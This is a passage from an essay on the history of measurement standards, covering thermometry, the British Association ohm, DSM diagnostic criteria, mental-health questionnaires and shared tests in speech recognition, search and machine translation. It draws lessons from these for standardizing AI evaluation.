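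Metrologists could compromise on the international temperature scale of 1927 because they agreed on what temperature was, which Thomson had defined some seventy years earlier, and were arguing over hundredths of a degree. The scale is therefore good evidence that scientists can revise a provisional standard once they have settled what they are measuring, but weaker evidence for agreeing on a standard before then. AI evaluation today most resembles thermometry in Regnault's time, and he made progress by comparing rival instruments, with no international standard.

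### The British Association ohm

Electrical resistance is a clearer case of an early standard that was wrong. In the 1850s telegraph engineers often stated resistance in miles of a particular wire, although wires of the same size conducted differently depending on the metal's purity. In 1860 the German manufacturer Werner Siemens proposed a reproducible unit, the resistance of a column of mercury one metre long and one square millimetre in cross-section at 0 °C. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed its own committee in 1861. Thomson was a leading member, and James Clerk Maxwell soon joined.

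The committee wanted a unit that fitted the units of length, time and energy, so that physicists could calculate the heat or work a current would produce without awkward conversion factors. It followed Wilhelm Weber's system, in which resistance has the dimensions of a speed, and set its unit at ten million metres per second. It then had to find a piece of wire with that resistance.

Maxwell and his colleagues spun a coil of wire in the Earth's magnetic field at King's College London. This generated a current in the coil, and the current turned a small magnet that hung at the centre. The Earth's field generated the current and also pulled the magnet back towards north, so the field's strength cancelled out of the calculation. They could then work out the coil's resistance from its dimensions, its speed and the angle of the magnet. They used this result to make standard coils, which the committee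 began to issue in 1865.

The coils had about 1.3% less resistance than the committee intended, but this made almost no difference to much of a telegraph engineer's work. Suppose an undersea cable has a resistance of 4 units per mile, and an engineer on shore measures 800 units between herself and a fault. She divides 800 by 4 and sends the repair ship out 200 miles. If every unit is 1.3% too small, both numbers are off by the same proportion and the fault is still 200 miles away. But if the factory had tested the cable in Siemens's units and she had divided by its figure without converting, she would have sent the ship about nine miles short. Engineers needed a common unit, and an incorrect one served them nearly as well as a correct one. A common unit also let them write a resistance into a contract and check the cable on delivery.

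Siemens's unit would have done those jobs too, and many engineers on the Continent used it. But the British committee had claimed that its coil matched a definition, and physicists could test that claim. In 1867 Joule heated water with an electric current, used the committee's standard to calculate the work done, and found that about 783 foot-pounds warmed a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. His earlier experiments, which warmed water by friction, had given about 772. A resistance unit that was 1.3% too small would explain nearly all of the difference. Siemens had chosen his unit by convention, so no experiment on heat could show that it was the wrong size.

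Joule could not tell from the result which experiment was at fault, and new measurements of the coil did not quickly settle the question. In the 1870s Friedrich Kohlrausch found that the unit was nearly 2% too large, while Henry Rowland found it about 1% too small. In the early 1880s Lord Rayleigh measured it at Cambridge and found it about 1.3% too small, and later work supported his figure.

An international congress in Paris in 1881 kept the British definition and chose Siemens's mercury column to reproduce it, but left the column's length open. A conference in 1884 set the length at 106 centimetres, and a congress in Chicago in 1893 changed it to 106.3. The correction had taken almost thirty years, but users of old measurements could convert them with little effort by multiplying a resistance in the old units by about 0.987.

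### Fixing a unit and fixing a method

The British committee set a unit of resistance, but engineers could choose how to measure a cable. An error in a unit changes every result by the same factor, so the results can still be compared, and multiplying them all by one number corrects them.

An error in a measurement method is harder to correct than one that a single conversion factor can fix. Regnault's mercury thermometers agreed at 100 °C but differed by 6.5 °C near 350 °C, so no single factor could convert one thermometer's readings into another's. Converting temperatures from the 1968 scale to the 1990 scale requires separate formulas for different ranges, because the scales prescribed instruments and methods of interpolation as well as fixed points.

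Metrologists have since given users more choice of method. Fellmuth describes the guide to the 1990 scale as mostly illustration, and expects the official instructions for the kelvin, the unit of temperature, to allow several methods. He warns that this could make a reported temperature ambiguous, so the instructions include a notation and an explanation of each method. When metrologists issued a provisional scale for very low temperatures in 1976, they approved several methods to ensure rapid adoption, and accepted that laboratories would get slightly different results.

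AI evaluation has no unit like the ohm. A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified is the share of that benchmark's tasks a model solved, and a percentage point on a new version would represent a different amount. A new version could also change models' scores by different amounts, or change their ranking. If the field agrees on test items, it therefore fixes both the method and the test's only unit, and multiplying old scores by a constant will not correct a mistake. The ohm is a better precedent for standardizing vocabulary, or a reporting format that names the method, than for standardizing tasks.

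### What AI researchers take from this history

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, draw on thermometry and car crash tests to argue that evaluators must repeatedly refine both their instruments and their idea of what they are measuring, since people often learn what they should measure by trying to measure it. For AI, they propose comparing test results from before release with what happens afterwards. For example, monitoring might show that a model's code works but that users often misunderstand it and apply it wrongly. Developers could then add a test of how easily people can read the code. Such comparisons would provide the outside evidence needed for a trial of rival methods.

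Weidinger and colleagues' account of thermometry is less reliable than the lesson they draw from it, that measurements need refinement. They associate Celsius with changes of phase, Fahrenheit with responses of the human body and Kelvin with quantum mechanics, as if each scale had revealed another aspect of temperature. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales measure the same quantity in degrees of different sizes, and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, based his scale on heat engines. Thomson and Joule's correction to the air thermometer would have been a better example of refinement. The need for refinement also doesn't settle when to standardize. Weidinger and colleagues want shared tools and stronger institutions, which favours some early agreement, but Regnault could compare thermometers only because people were still using different ones.

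In *Metrology for AI* (2019), Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo ask AI researchers to treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument and to state its precision (how much repeated measurements vary) and its resolution (the smallest difference it can detect). A metre stick is too coarse to compare the thickness of two sheets of paper, and a benchmark may likewise be too coarse to distinguish two AI systems, but researchers often rank systems without checking.

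Welty and colleagues use the example of WS353, a popular test of whether a system can judge how similar two words are. Its designers asked 13 to 16 people to rate each of 353 pairs of words from 0 to 10. A system scores well if it ranks the pairs in roughly the same order as the average human rating. Four published systems scored from 0.739 to 0.841, where 1 is a perfect match. When Welty and colleagues compared each system with one rater at a time, the best system's scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.70. They found no statistically significant difference between any two of the four systems.

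That conclusion may be too harsh. Averaging over many raters is meant to remove the disagreement between individuals, and the significance test doesn't appear to account for the same raters judging every system. The team also had new people rate the pairs, twice, and the four systems came out in the same order both times. But the scores dropped a good deal. The best system fell from 0.841 to 0.748 and then to 0.670, below the worst system's original score. A researcher who compared a new system's score on one set of ratings with an old system's score on another could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

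A requirement to report the precision of benchmark scores would be a useful early standard. Researchers can meet it with any benchmark and remain free to replace a poor one, though precision doesn't show whether a benchmark is valid.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The official gold point moved from 1063 to 1064.43 °C even though gold itself had not changed. The word ratings, however, moved partly because of changes in the world. People gave "Arafat" and "peace" an average similarity of 6.73 in the original data and 1.19 in one of the repeats. Welty and colleagues suggest that such changes reflect how well known the people named in the test still were. A metrologist can treat a drifting measurement of gold as a fault in the instrument, but an evaluator may be unable to tell whether the instrument or the thing it measures has drifted. Unlike gold, an AI model can also be adapted to the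 test, because developers can train it on similar tasks.

Temperature and resistance also appear in many physical laws. Joule could check a resistance against the heat produced by a current because a law connects the two. No comparable law relates a model's score in chemistry to the help it gives a novice. Regnault worked without an accepted theory of temperature, so evaluators may not need a theory to make progress either. But he could assume that a body has only one temperature. A model probably does not have only one level of programming ability, since its performance depends so much on the prompt and the tools. If two coding tests disagree, one may be faulty, or they may measure different abilities. The constructs are also hard to define, as well as contested, because, as Weidinger and colleagues point out, designers deliberately leave the uses of generative AI systems open.

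About twenty years passed between revisions of the temperature scale, and correcting the ohm took almost thirty. But Weidinger and colleagues observe that developers of AI benchmarks expect their benchmarks to lose much of their usefulness within months. A standard for testing AI might therefore become irrelevant before its first correction.

Temperature and resistance are also famous examples partly because attempts to measure them succeeded. Chemists who thought heat was a substance distinguished "free" caloric, which raised a body's temperature, from "combined" caloric, which did not. Science today has no unit for either, and few people would choose them to illustrate progress in measurement. A fair estimate of how often early standards help would have to include quantities that turned out to be confused or nonexistent. Even where measurement succeeded, it is unclear how much early standards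 contributed, since thermometers improved for two centuries before the first international scale.

Metrology offers little guidance on recognizing a confused quantity. Welty and colleagues note that its framework does not define validity and suggest that evaluators borrow the idea from psychometrics, the measurement of mental properties.

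## The history of psychological measurement: diagnoses, questionnaires and intelligence tests

Physicists defined temperature before they agreed on an international scale for it, but psychiatrists and psychologists standardized their measurements without that advantage. They still dispute whether depression is one illness or several, and no blood test or brain scan can show whether a particular patient has it. Some of their standards are now old enough to show what can happen when a field agrees on how to measure something it doesn't yet understand.

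### Checklists for diagnosis

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM, is the American Psychiatric Association's catalogue of mental disorders. Its first two editions were slim and gave clinicians little guidance on making diagnoses. In the 1970s schizophrenia seemed to be about twice as common in the United States as in Britain, and it was unclear whether more Americans had the illness or American psychiatrists applied the diagnosis more broadly. The answer mattered to patients because lithium helped people with bipolar disorder but not people with schizophrenia.

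*The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (Hyman, 2010) describes how the third edition, DSM-III, dealt with this in 1980. Its designers wrote checklists of things a clinician could readily observe or ask about, and ran field tests to see whether different clinicians reached the same diagnosis. A diagnosis of schizophrenia now required at least six months of continuous illness at some point in the patient's life. Major depression required at least five of nine symptoms for at least two weeks.

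The transatlantic difference disappeared. American psychiatrists, unlike British ones, had been diagnosing schizophrenia in people with short, acute episodes, and the six-month rule ended the practice. Some of these patients were rediagnosed with bipolar disorder and could then be considered for lithium treatment. More reliable diagnoses also helped research on treatment. *Problem-sustaining patterns* credits them with moving the field from disputes between schools of therapy to decades of studies on which treatments work for which diagnosis.

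But Hyman finds no empirical basis for requiring six months, and the World Health Organization's manual requires only one. The American and British numbers came to agree because psychiatrists in both countries were using the same definition, but this agreement did not show that the definition was right.

The depression checklist has a different weakness, which is that it can give the same diagnosis to patients who share few symptoms. One of the five required symptoms must be low mood or loss of interest, but the rule still allows 227 combinations. Two patients with the same diagnosis may overlap on only one of the nine items. *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology* observes that they may even have no specific symptom in common, since a single item covers both sleeping too little and sleeping too much.

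Checklists did not make diagnosis permanently reliable either. In the field trials for the fifth edition, DSM-5, clinicians who separately interviewed the same patients had an agreement score of only 0.28 on major depression, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### How the categories came to govern research

The thinking behind DSM-III came largely from two psychiatrists, Eli Robins and Samuel Guze. In 1970 they proposed five kinds of evidence for a diagnosis: clinical description, laboratory studies, clear separation from other disorders, follow-up of patients, and studies of their families. They expected the evidence to converge on valid definitions as knowledge accumulated, so the checklists were supposed to improve.

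Hyman directed the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), a US government agency that funds research on mental disorders, from 1996 to 2001. He saw that the panels judging its grant applications almost always required researchers to use DSM criteria, and that journal editors and referees generally did the same. The diagnoses also determined whether insurers would pay for treatment, and scientists judged animal models of a disease by how closely the models resembled a DSM disorder. Hyman describes the result as "an unintended epistemic prison" in which the categories limited the questions investigators could ask, although most investigators knew the categories were provisional.

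His best example concerns drugs for schizophrenia:

1. Existing drugs reduced hallucinations and delusions, but patients remained disabled, largely because of poor working memory and other cognitive problems.
2. Scientists already had useful leads for treating these problems.
3. The DSM criteria for schizophrenia did not mention them.
4. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States, took the DSM to be the consensus of the field. It held that it could not by itself recognize cognitive symptoms as something a company could develop a drug for.
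5. NIMH, the FDA, academics and drug companies had to hold a series of special meetings to create a way round the obstacle.

A second example is less convincing. In the 1990s many research groups looked for the genes behind mental disorders, and NIMH had funded them to collect only enough information about each subject to make a DSM diagnosis. When several of these studies found nothing, the researchers had little other information they could use to regroup the subjects. But Hyman concedes that the genetic methods of the time were inadequate, so the studies might have failed even with better categories.

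Hyman ran the agency that paid for much of the research, so his testimony is strong evidence of how the manual gained its power. It cannot show how much faster psychiatry would have progressed without the manual. *Towards a genuinely medical model* argues that many of the DSM's problems were "revealed by studies it made possible". Researchers found that most people with one disorder also qualify for another, and that there is often no clear gap between people with and without a disorder. They could hardly have counted these overlaps while each clinician used their own definitions.

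Psychiatrists learned a good deal from their imperfect standard, but they have been much slower to correct it. Hyman, writing while he served on a revision committee, explains that changing the criteria would undercut existing figures for how common each disorder is and make old drug trials harder to apply, while leaving them alone would entrench the mistakes. DSM-5 appeared in 2013 and kept most of the categories.

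He accepts the need for a shared language, and even diagnosis by symptoms, for which he sees no reasonable alternative in 1980, but he objects that the designers fixed more than they had to. They split mental illness into many narrowly specified disorders and made nearly all of them yes-or-no categories. Doctors, by contrast, measure blood pressure on a continuous scale and set thresholds for treatment, which they move when follow-up studies show where the risk begins. If DSM-III had used similar scales where they fitted, a committee could have moved a threshold without redefining the illness.

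### NIMH looks for a way out

Around 2010 NIMH began the Research Domain Criteria project. Researchers would choose a basic function, such as the response to threat or reward, and study it in people with various diagnoses or none. This replaced the usual design of comparing people who had a diagnosis, such as depression, with healthy people. The evidence would range from genes and brain circuits to behaviour and self-reports. NIMH hoped the data would eventually lead to better categories.

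In April 2013, weeks before DSM-5 came out, NIMH's director Thomas Insel announced that the institute would turn its research away from DSM categories. In May he and the incoming president of the American Psychiatric Association issued a joint statement calling the DSM still the best information available for clinical diagnosis. NIMH's project, the Research Domain Criteria, has influenced much research since then, but it has not produced a diagnostic manual, and clinicians and insurers still use the DSM.

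This might be lock-in, or it might mean that nothing better is ready. Liebowitz and Margolis would ask to see the superior alternative, and psychiatry doesn't have one. Apart from neurological conditions such as Huntington's disease, no laboratory or imaging test confirms any of the main DSM disorders. Hyman would reply that psychiatry lacks an alternative partly because grants were tied to the old categories for thirty years. The history fits both explanations. It also shows that a funder can stop requiring a standard in its own grants fairly quickly but has little power over the clinics and insurers that also depend on it.

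### Four questionnaires for every grant

In July 2020 NIMH again promoted common measures, this time with Wellcome, a large British charity that funds medical research. They announced that researchers who studied depression or anxiety with their money would have to use specified questionnaires. These were the PHQ-9 (depression), GAD-7 (anxiety) and WHODAS (everyday functioning) for adults, and the RCADS for children. People filling in the PHQ-9 rate how often in the past two weeks they have been bothered by each of nine problems, which closely match the DSM's symptoms of depression. A copy of an NIMH notice at Illinois Tech also lists a DSM-5 questionnaire on symptoms that cut across diagnoses.

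The funders had a real problem to solve. In *Common Measures for National Institute of Mental Health Funded Research*, Barch, Gotlib and colleagues (2016) had already warned that the variety of measures made it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to combine data from different studies. Researchers had developed more than 280 scales for depressive symptoms over a century, according to Krause, Chung and colleagues (2021) in *The challenge of ensuring affordability, sustainability, consistency, and adaptability*. One review found 19 instruments in 30 trials of treatments for depressed adolescents. Questionnaires for the same condition also ask about different symptoms. Another review found that the overlap in symptoms ranged from 29% for bipolar disorder to 58% for obsessive-compulsive disorder.

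Miranda Wolpert, Wellcome's director of mental health, argued that without common metrics scientists cannot know whether they are investigating the same thing (Dalzell, 2020, *Common metrics for mental health?*). Wellcome (2022) compared the measures it wanted with those doctors use to monitor diabetes and with five-year survival in cancer. The comparison is too favorable to questionnaires, because a patient's answers depend on how she understands the questions, while her survival does not.

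Two months after the announcement, Patalay and Fried made four objections in *Prescribing measures*. They accepted that common measures have obvious benefits, but thought that requiring these four measures would do harm.

Their first premise is that a scale built for one purpose may not work for another. The PHQ-9 is a short questionnaire that screens the general population for depression. Its designers did not intend it to track the severity of a patient's depression during treatment, and it correlates only moderately with scales made for clinics. Wellcome planned to spend £200 million on depression and anxiety in young people, but none of the 81 school-based studies of such problems in one review had used the Revised Children's Anxiety and Depression Scale (RCADS).

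Krause and colleagues, including Wolpert, had all worked on common-metrics projects. They concede that these scales are only "good enough", but reply that the scales researchers choose freely aren't necessarily better. Trials of treatments for adolescent depression most often use the Children's Depression Rating Scale, yet a systematic review found only six studies of how well it works in depressed adolescents, none of which had checked whether its questions cover the right content. This is a good answer to the claim that free choice leads to validated measures, but it isn't evidence that the PHQ-9 suits a school.

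Secondly, Patalay and Fried argue that the PHQ-9's nine questions narrow what researchers can find. Common depression scales cover more than 50 symptoms between them. The PHQ-9 has no question about anger, which is common among depressed people and is linked to worse outcomes. They also feared that the requirement would bring back the DSM's definition of depression just as researchers were moving beyond it. The funders answer that the questionnaires are a minimum. Wellcome's *Common metrics in mental health research* lets researchers add as many other measures as they like and choose a different one as the main outcome of a trial. Patalay and Fried had anticipated this answer, arguing that a large population survey may have room for only a few questions about mental health, and the required ones will use it up. Here they seem to be right, although Wellcome accepts shorter versions, or none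 at all, in exceptional cases.

The third objection is that trials sharing a scale can also share its errors. Suppose a sedating drug lowers a patient's score for bad sleep from 3 to 0 and her score for tiredness from 3 to 1. Her PHQ-9 total falls by 5 points out of a possible 27, although her mood is no better. Ten trials that all use the PHQ-9 could find the same improvement, and their agreement would look like strong evidence. A trial with a different scale might have exposed the problem. This is a strong objection to using the PHQ-9 alone. If every trial reports both the PHQ-9 and a scale its researchers choose, readers can compare the trials and see whether a result depends on the scale.

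Finally, Patalay and Fried predicted a two-tier science, in which reviewers would favour studies that used the approved questionnaires over equally good ones that did not. Long-running surveys might switch questionnaires to win funding and so lose continuity in their data. They also expected other gatekeepers to copy the rule and apply it less flexibly than its inventors. Some of this spread was deliberate. Wellcome lists the journals *JAMA Psychiatry* and *Lancet Psychiatry* as members of the board that oversees the measures, and *Common measures in mental health* (Farber, Gage and colleagues, 2023) presents the scheme as a joint initiative by funders and journals. But Canada's national funder of health research, CIHR, was more cautious than its partners. According to its *Common Measures in Mental Health Research*, using the questionnaires did not affect applicants' eligibility or ratings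 in CIHR's pilot.

Patalay and Fried asked the funders to approve a wider set of scales, pay for validation before requiring any of them, and slow the process down. They cited the DSM as a warning that a standard can be hard to reverse despite good intentions to re-evaluate it.

### Can the questionnaires be corrected?

A later study found evidence of a fault in the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), the best-known of the four. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Patient Health Questionnaire can be confusing to participants* reports that 849 adults filled in the questionnaire and then explained how they had understood it. Researchers asked them to imagine, for example, that they had overslept every day on holiday. A person who enjoyed the extra sleep could answer "nearly every day", because it happened, or "not at all", because it didn't bother her. Of the participants, 62% did not interpret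 the questions consistently. According to Insel's *Measures That Matter*, the PHQ-9 is the most common depression measure among the minority of American clinicians who measure their patients' progress, so the ambiguity affects a lot of data.

Wellcome is now paying for continually updated reviews of how valid and reliable the four questionnaires are in different populations. *Building the Field with Harmonized and Context-Sensitive Measurement in Mental Health* (Krause, Gosling and colleagues, 2026) describes the project and calls the four a "pragmatic starting point". Patalay and Fried recommended something close to this, but they wanted the validation first. Because the reviews will cover only these four questionnaires, they may reveal faults without showing which other questionnaires would do better.

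If the funders replace a questionnaire, they will need a way to keep the old data usable. Krause and colleagues proposed item banks in 2021. Statisticians estimate how severe a person's depression has to be before she is likely to agree with each statement in the bank. People agree with "I felt sad" at lower levels of depression than "I felt that life was not worth living". A person's answers to any handful of these statements then place her on a common scale, so two clinics can use different statements and still compare results. The same method can link fixed questionnaires, and the PROsetta Stone project has published tables that convert scores on several depression and anxiety scales.

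The method assumes that all the questions measure one thing. Patalay and Fried cite evidence that even the nine questions of the PHQ-9 may not measure one thing in clinical patients. Conversion is therefore least trustworthy for the constructs researchers doubt most, and these are also the constructs for which they are most likely to want a new questionnaire. Item banks also cost money to maintain, and researchers in child and adolescent mental health have been slow to adopt the main one.

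### When nobody shares a measure

Most of psychology has the opposite problem. In *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023) complain that psychologists treat measures like toothbrushes and don't want to use anyone else's. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, their main finding was that researchers use most psychological measures only once or twice, and that nearly all widely reused tests come from clinical psychology.

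When one team uses a questionnaire once and nobody uses it again, researchers don't learn whether its scores are stable, whether it works in another country or whether it predicts anything. If two studies of loneliness use different scales and get different results, readers can't tell whether the difference comes from the people or the questions. A field can publish this way for decades without learning much. Elson and colleagues propose guidelines to promote standardized measures.

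Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024), in *The proliferation of measures in psychology*, reply that variety is a natural part of science. They concede that it sometimes indicates questionable research practices, but argue that it also helps theories develop and that restricting it might hold psychology back. A healthy field that tried many measures and kept the best would drop most of them, but it would do so because they had done worse than others in comparisons. A measure that appears in only one study has usually not been compared with another.

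Clinical psychology, where people outside research need scores they can use, has shared measures, along with complaints about their dominance. Elsewhere in psychology, researchers are free to choose their own measures, and few results can be compared. This is some of the best evidence for standardizing early, since it suggests that researchers left to themselves may not converge at all.

### Intelligence tests

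Standard tests of intelligence came to define what they measured. In 1905 Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised a series of tasks to identify French schoolchildren who needed special teaching. Lewis Terman published an American version, the Stanford-Binet, in 1916, and the US Army tested more than a million recruits during the First World War. When critics asked what the scores meant, the psychologist Edwin Boring answered in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test". He offered this as a narrow starting point, to serve until further research justified a broader definition, though people often quote it as an admission of circularity.

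The Stanford-Binet was hard to move away from because designers of later tests often defended them by showing that their scores correlated with Stanford-Binet scores. A new test that measured something the Stanford-Binet missed would have looked worse by this criterion, however good it was.

Intelligence scores predict school results fairly well, which gave the tests some outside support. In 1984, James Flynn used results from people who had taken both an old and a new version of a test to show that average American scores had risen by nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Flynn doubted that intelligence had grown so much. Without decades of similar tests, nobody would have discovered how far scores could drift from the intelligence they were meant to measure.

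### Which of these pressures apply to AI evaluation

The DSM is hard to replace mainly because people outside research rely on it. An insurer needs a diagnosis before it pays a claim, and a drug regulator needs a consensus it can cite. Neither has to believe that the categories are valid. AI evaluation is starting to gain similar users through the EU's AI Act and government procurement. The schizophrenia case suggests that a regulator that recognizes only the agreed tests may find it hard to act on a risk those tests don't cover. AI has no equivalent of medical billing yet, though pass marks in purchasing contracts would come close.

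Funding rules are easier to compare between psychology and AI. A few large funders could require a common AI benchmark, as NIMH and Wellcome required the PHQ-9, and could later drop the requirement. Convenience may matter more than funding rules. The PHQ-9 is short and free, and Krause and colleagues acknowledge that cost influenced the choice of questionnaires. Benchmarks that come installed with popular software are similarly convenient, whether or not funders require them.

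The need to preserve long data series should constrain AI evaluators much less than psychiatrists. Nobody can now ask the patients in a 1985 trial better questions, but an evaluator can run a new test on an old model as long as its developer keeps the model available, and can rescore old answers if someone has saved them. Wellcome requires its researchers to report the answer to every question as well as the total, which allows similar rescoring. AI benchmarks also become obsolete so quickly that few have a long data series to preserve.

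Psychiatry and AI evaluation both lack an accepted external check on what their tests measure. But AI evaluators, unlike psychiatrists, can train a model to have a particular skill, or to hide it, and see whether the test detects the difference.

DSM-III also gives reason to doubt that vocabulary is always safe to standardize early, because its designers' main aim was to give clinicians a common language. Agreed terms for what an evaluator did, such as what counts as one attempt, leave researchers free to dispute which abilities a model has. But an official list of defined capabilities and risks would be much more like a diagnostic manual. If funders and regulators organized their work around such a list, a researcher who suspected that two entries were really one, or that an important one was missing, might struggle to get a grant to find out.

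## Shared tests in earlier AI research

Several branches of AI agreed on common tests decades ago, when their systems still worked badly. The best-documented cases are speech recognition, text search and machine translation. Government agencies organized the speech recognition and text search tests and paid for much of the work, while researchers came to use the machine translation test out of habit.

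### Speech recognition after Pierce's letter

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Labs, published a letter attacking speech recognition research. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarizes his argument that people hear only a small part of what a speaker says and guess the rest, so a general-purpose machine would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Pierce also called the research a deception and a waste of money that had produced no solid knowledge. Bell Labs stopped its work on speech recognition for several years.

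The US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, paid for a speech programme from 1971 to 1976 and began another in the mid-1980s. The linguist Mark Liberman described the new programme in his 2010 obituary of Fred Jelinek, a pioneer of the field. Charles Wayne, the official in charge, designed it to withstand accusations like Pierce's:

1. Every team developed its system on the same recordings.
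2. NIST tested all the systems on new recordings and did the scoring, so no team marked its own work.
3. The measure of success was fixed in advance.
4. When the results came out, the teams had to explain their methods to DARPA and to one another.

The measure was the word error rate. Suppose a speaker says "send the ship to the harbour" and the machine writes "send a big ship to harbour". The machine has replaced one word, added one and dropped one. That makes three errors in a six-word sentence, or 50%. Some researchers disliked the testing regime, and Liberman recalls one complaint that it was like being back in first grade.

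Error rates fell substantially. IBM's recognizer got about 43% of the words wrong in recorded telephone conversations in 1995, and in 2017 the company reported an error rate of 5.5% on a similar test. The organizers also kept making the task harder, moving from sentences read aloud from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words to newspaper articles, news broadcasts and telephone calls. Each change made old and new scores harder to compare, but the measure stayed the same.

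Speech recognition was well suited to early agreement on a test, because listeners rarely dispute which words a speaker said. The word error rate has faults, such as counting a missed "the" as heavily as a missed "not", but it is close to what researchers wanted to reduce. Most constructs in today's AI evaluations are much less clear.

The tests may still have discouraged new ideas, as Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan argued in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* (1996). A new approach usually does worse at first than one that many teams have refined for years, so a laboratory that has to report its error rate regularly has a reason to keep refining the old approach. Bourlard and Morgan had worked on neural networks for speech, which replaced much of the older technology after about 2010. The tests may not have caused the delay, because the networks that eventually succeeded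 needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1996.

Pierce's complaint about knowledge was also partly justified. Researchers achieved the lower error rates that the tests rewarded. A history of the field presented at the Saras Institute attributes this improvement to refined methods, faster computers and more data, and finds that knowledge of how people recognize speech grew less.

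### The TREC search evaluations

Around 1990, Wayne also asked Donna Harman, a researcher at NIST, to help build a large collection of documents for testing search programs. She persuaded DARPA to share it with outsiders, and in 1992 NIST held the first Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) tell TREC's history and try to estimate its economic value in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*.

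A TREC test consisted of documents, a set of queries, and judgements of which documents were relevant to each query. Earlier researchers had mostly used collections of 12,000 documents or fewer, but the first TREC had about 750,000. That was too many to read for every query, so NIST's assessors read only the documents that the competing programs had ranked near the top. According to NIST's *shared data and community evaluations*, a set of slides on TREC's origins, the agency took on a cost that no single team could bear, and each year's lessons informed the next dataset. But the scoring treated any document the assessors hadn't read as irrelevant, so a later program that worked in a new way could find a relevant document and get no credit for it.

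Search programs improved quickly in the first years. One team tested each year's version of its program on the original 1992 collection and found average gains of 20 to 25% a year up to 1997. Companies used the results too. In about 1994, Eric Brewer, a Berkeley professor, was looking for a search technique, and colleagues pointed him to a formula in a TREC paper. The formula became the basis of Inktomi, an early web search engine. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with reviving research on search. He also told Rowe and colleagues that TREC had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those that companies were using.

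For the economic study, which NIST commissioned, researchers first considered asking people what they would have spent without TREC, but many replied that they would have done different research altogether. The survey therefore used a bidding game. For example, for a university group with four researchers that had used TREC for ten years, the survey's formula added a yearly fee for data access to half the cost of their labour. The first question would have been whether TREC had contributed at least $3.1 million to the group's research. If the answer was no, the next question would have used about $1.7 million, and if it was yes, a higher figure.

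Benefits estimated from the American responses totaled $105 million for 1992 to 2009. Extrapolating to organizations that had not replied raised the total to $153 million. The costs were about $30 million. After the researchers discounted later years at 7%, the benefits were 3.35 times the costs without the extrapolation and 5.07 times with it.

These ratios are less exact than they look. The study used answers from only 93 people. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that many of them probably took part because TREC had helped them, and that the first sum mentioned in a bidding game can influence the answer. They assumed that without TREC nobody would ever have started a similar programme, although their interviews suggested that another agency might eventually have done so. On the other hand, they left out the time that ordinary users saved. The text gives the investment as $41.7 million in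 one place, but the itemized costs add up to $29.0 million. The reported benefits are well above even the larger figure.

TREC was probably worth the money, but it provided free data and an annual meeting as well as a common method. Most universities could not have built large collections themselves, and they valued the data most. Researchers who already had money for data said they gained more from the methods and workshops, which suggests that the common method had some value of its own. But Cyril Cleverdon had devised the basic technique at Cranfield in England in the 1950s, so researchers had been using and criticizing it for more than thirty years before NIST adopted it on this scale.

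A common test did not prevent misleading claims of progress either. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, gathered a decade of published results on several TREC collections. Dozens of papers reported an improvement, but there was little sign that search had improved over the decade. Researchers had usually compared their new program with a weak one, often worse than the median entry in the original TREC competition, even though better, comparable scores were public. The case for early standardization assumes that comparable results expose weak work, but these results did so only after someone compared them.

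### How BLEU scores a translation

In 2002 researchers at IBM published BLEU, which automatically scores a machine's translation by comparing it with one or more human translations of the same text. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) describes the basic idea as counting how many of the machine's word sequences also occur in the human version.

Suppose a human translator wrote "the old bridge was closed for repairs on Monday", and a machine wrote "the old bridge was shut for repairs on Monday". BLEU usually compares sequences of one to four words in the two sentences.

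| Length of sequence | Number in the machine's version | Number also in the human version | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 | 8 | 0.889 |
| 2 words | 8 | 6 | 0.750 |
| 3 words | 7 | 4 | 0.571 |
| 4 words | 6 | 2 | 0.333 |

The score is the fourth root of the product of the four shares. Here the score is 0.597, which researchers would usually multiply by 100 and report as 59.7.

BLEU penalizes short translations because it does not directly check whether the machine left anything out. If the human version has r words and the machine's has only c, the score is multiplied by e^(1 − r/c). If the machine wrote only "the old bridge was closed", it would have perfect shares of matching words and phrases, but the penalty would cut its score from 100 to 44.9.

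The example also shows what BLEU fails to measure. "Shut" is a good translation, but the sentence scored only 59.7. If the machine had written "closed" but changed Monday to Sunday, it would have scored 86.3 despite giving the wrong day. The scrambled sentence "for repairs on Monday shut the old bridge was" would also have scored 59.7, because it contains the same matching sequences. Some of these scoring errors even out over thousands of sentences, so researchers calculate BLEU for a whole test set.

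BLEU made experiments much faster. Judging translations by hand takes time and bilingual readers, but once a human translation exists, a computer can score any number of machine versions against it with almost no extra work. *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* (2016) lists the advantages as quick feedback on which changes help, cheap comparison between research groups, and freedom from the biases of individual judges. Developers could also let a program adjust its own settings to raise its score. A researcher with twenty ideas could try them all and keep the ones that worked, as long as a higher BLEU score meant a better translation.

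### The evidence against BLEU

In 2006 Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn showed in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that a sentence can often be scrambled in a huge number of ways without lowering its BLEU score. They also reported a competition in which the system that human judges ranked first came only sixth on BLEU. BLEU particularly underrated systems built from hand-written grammar rules, which tended to choose different words from the human translator.

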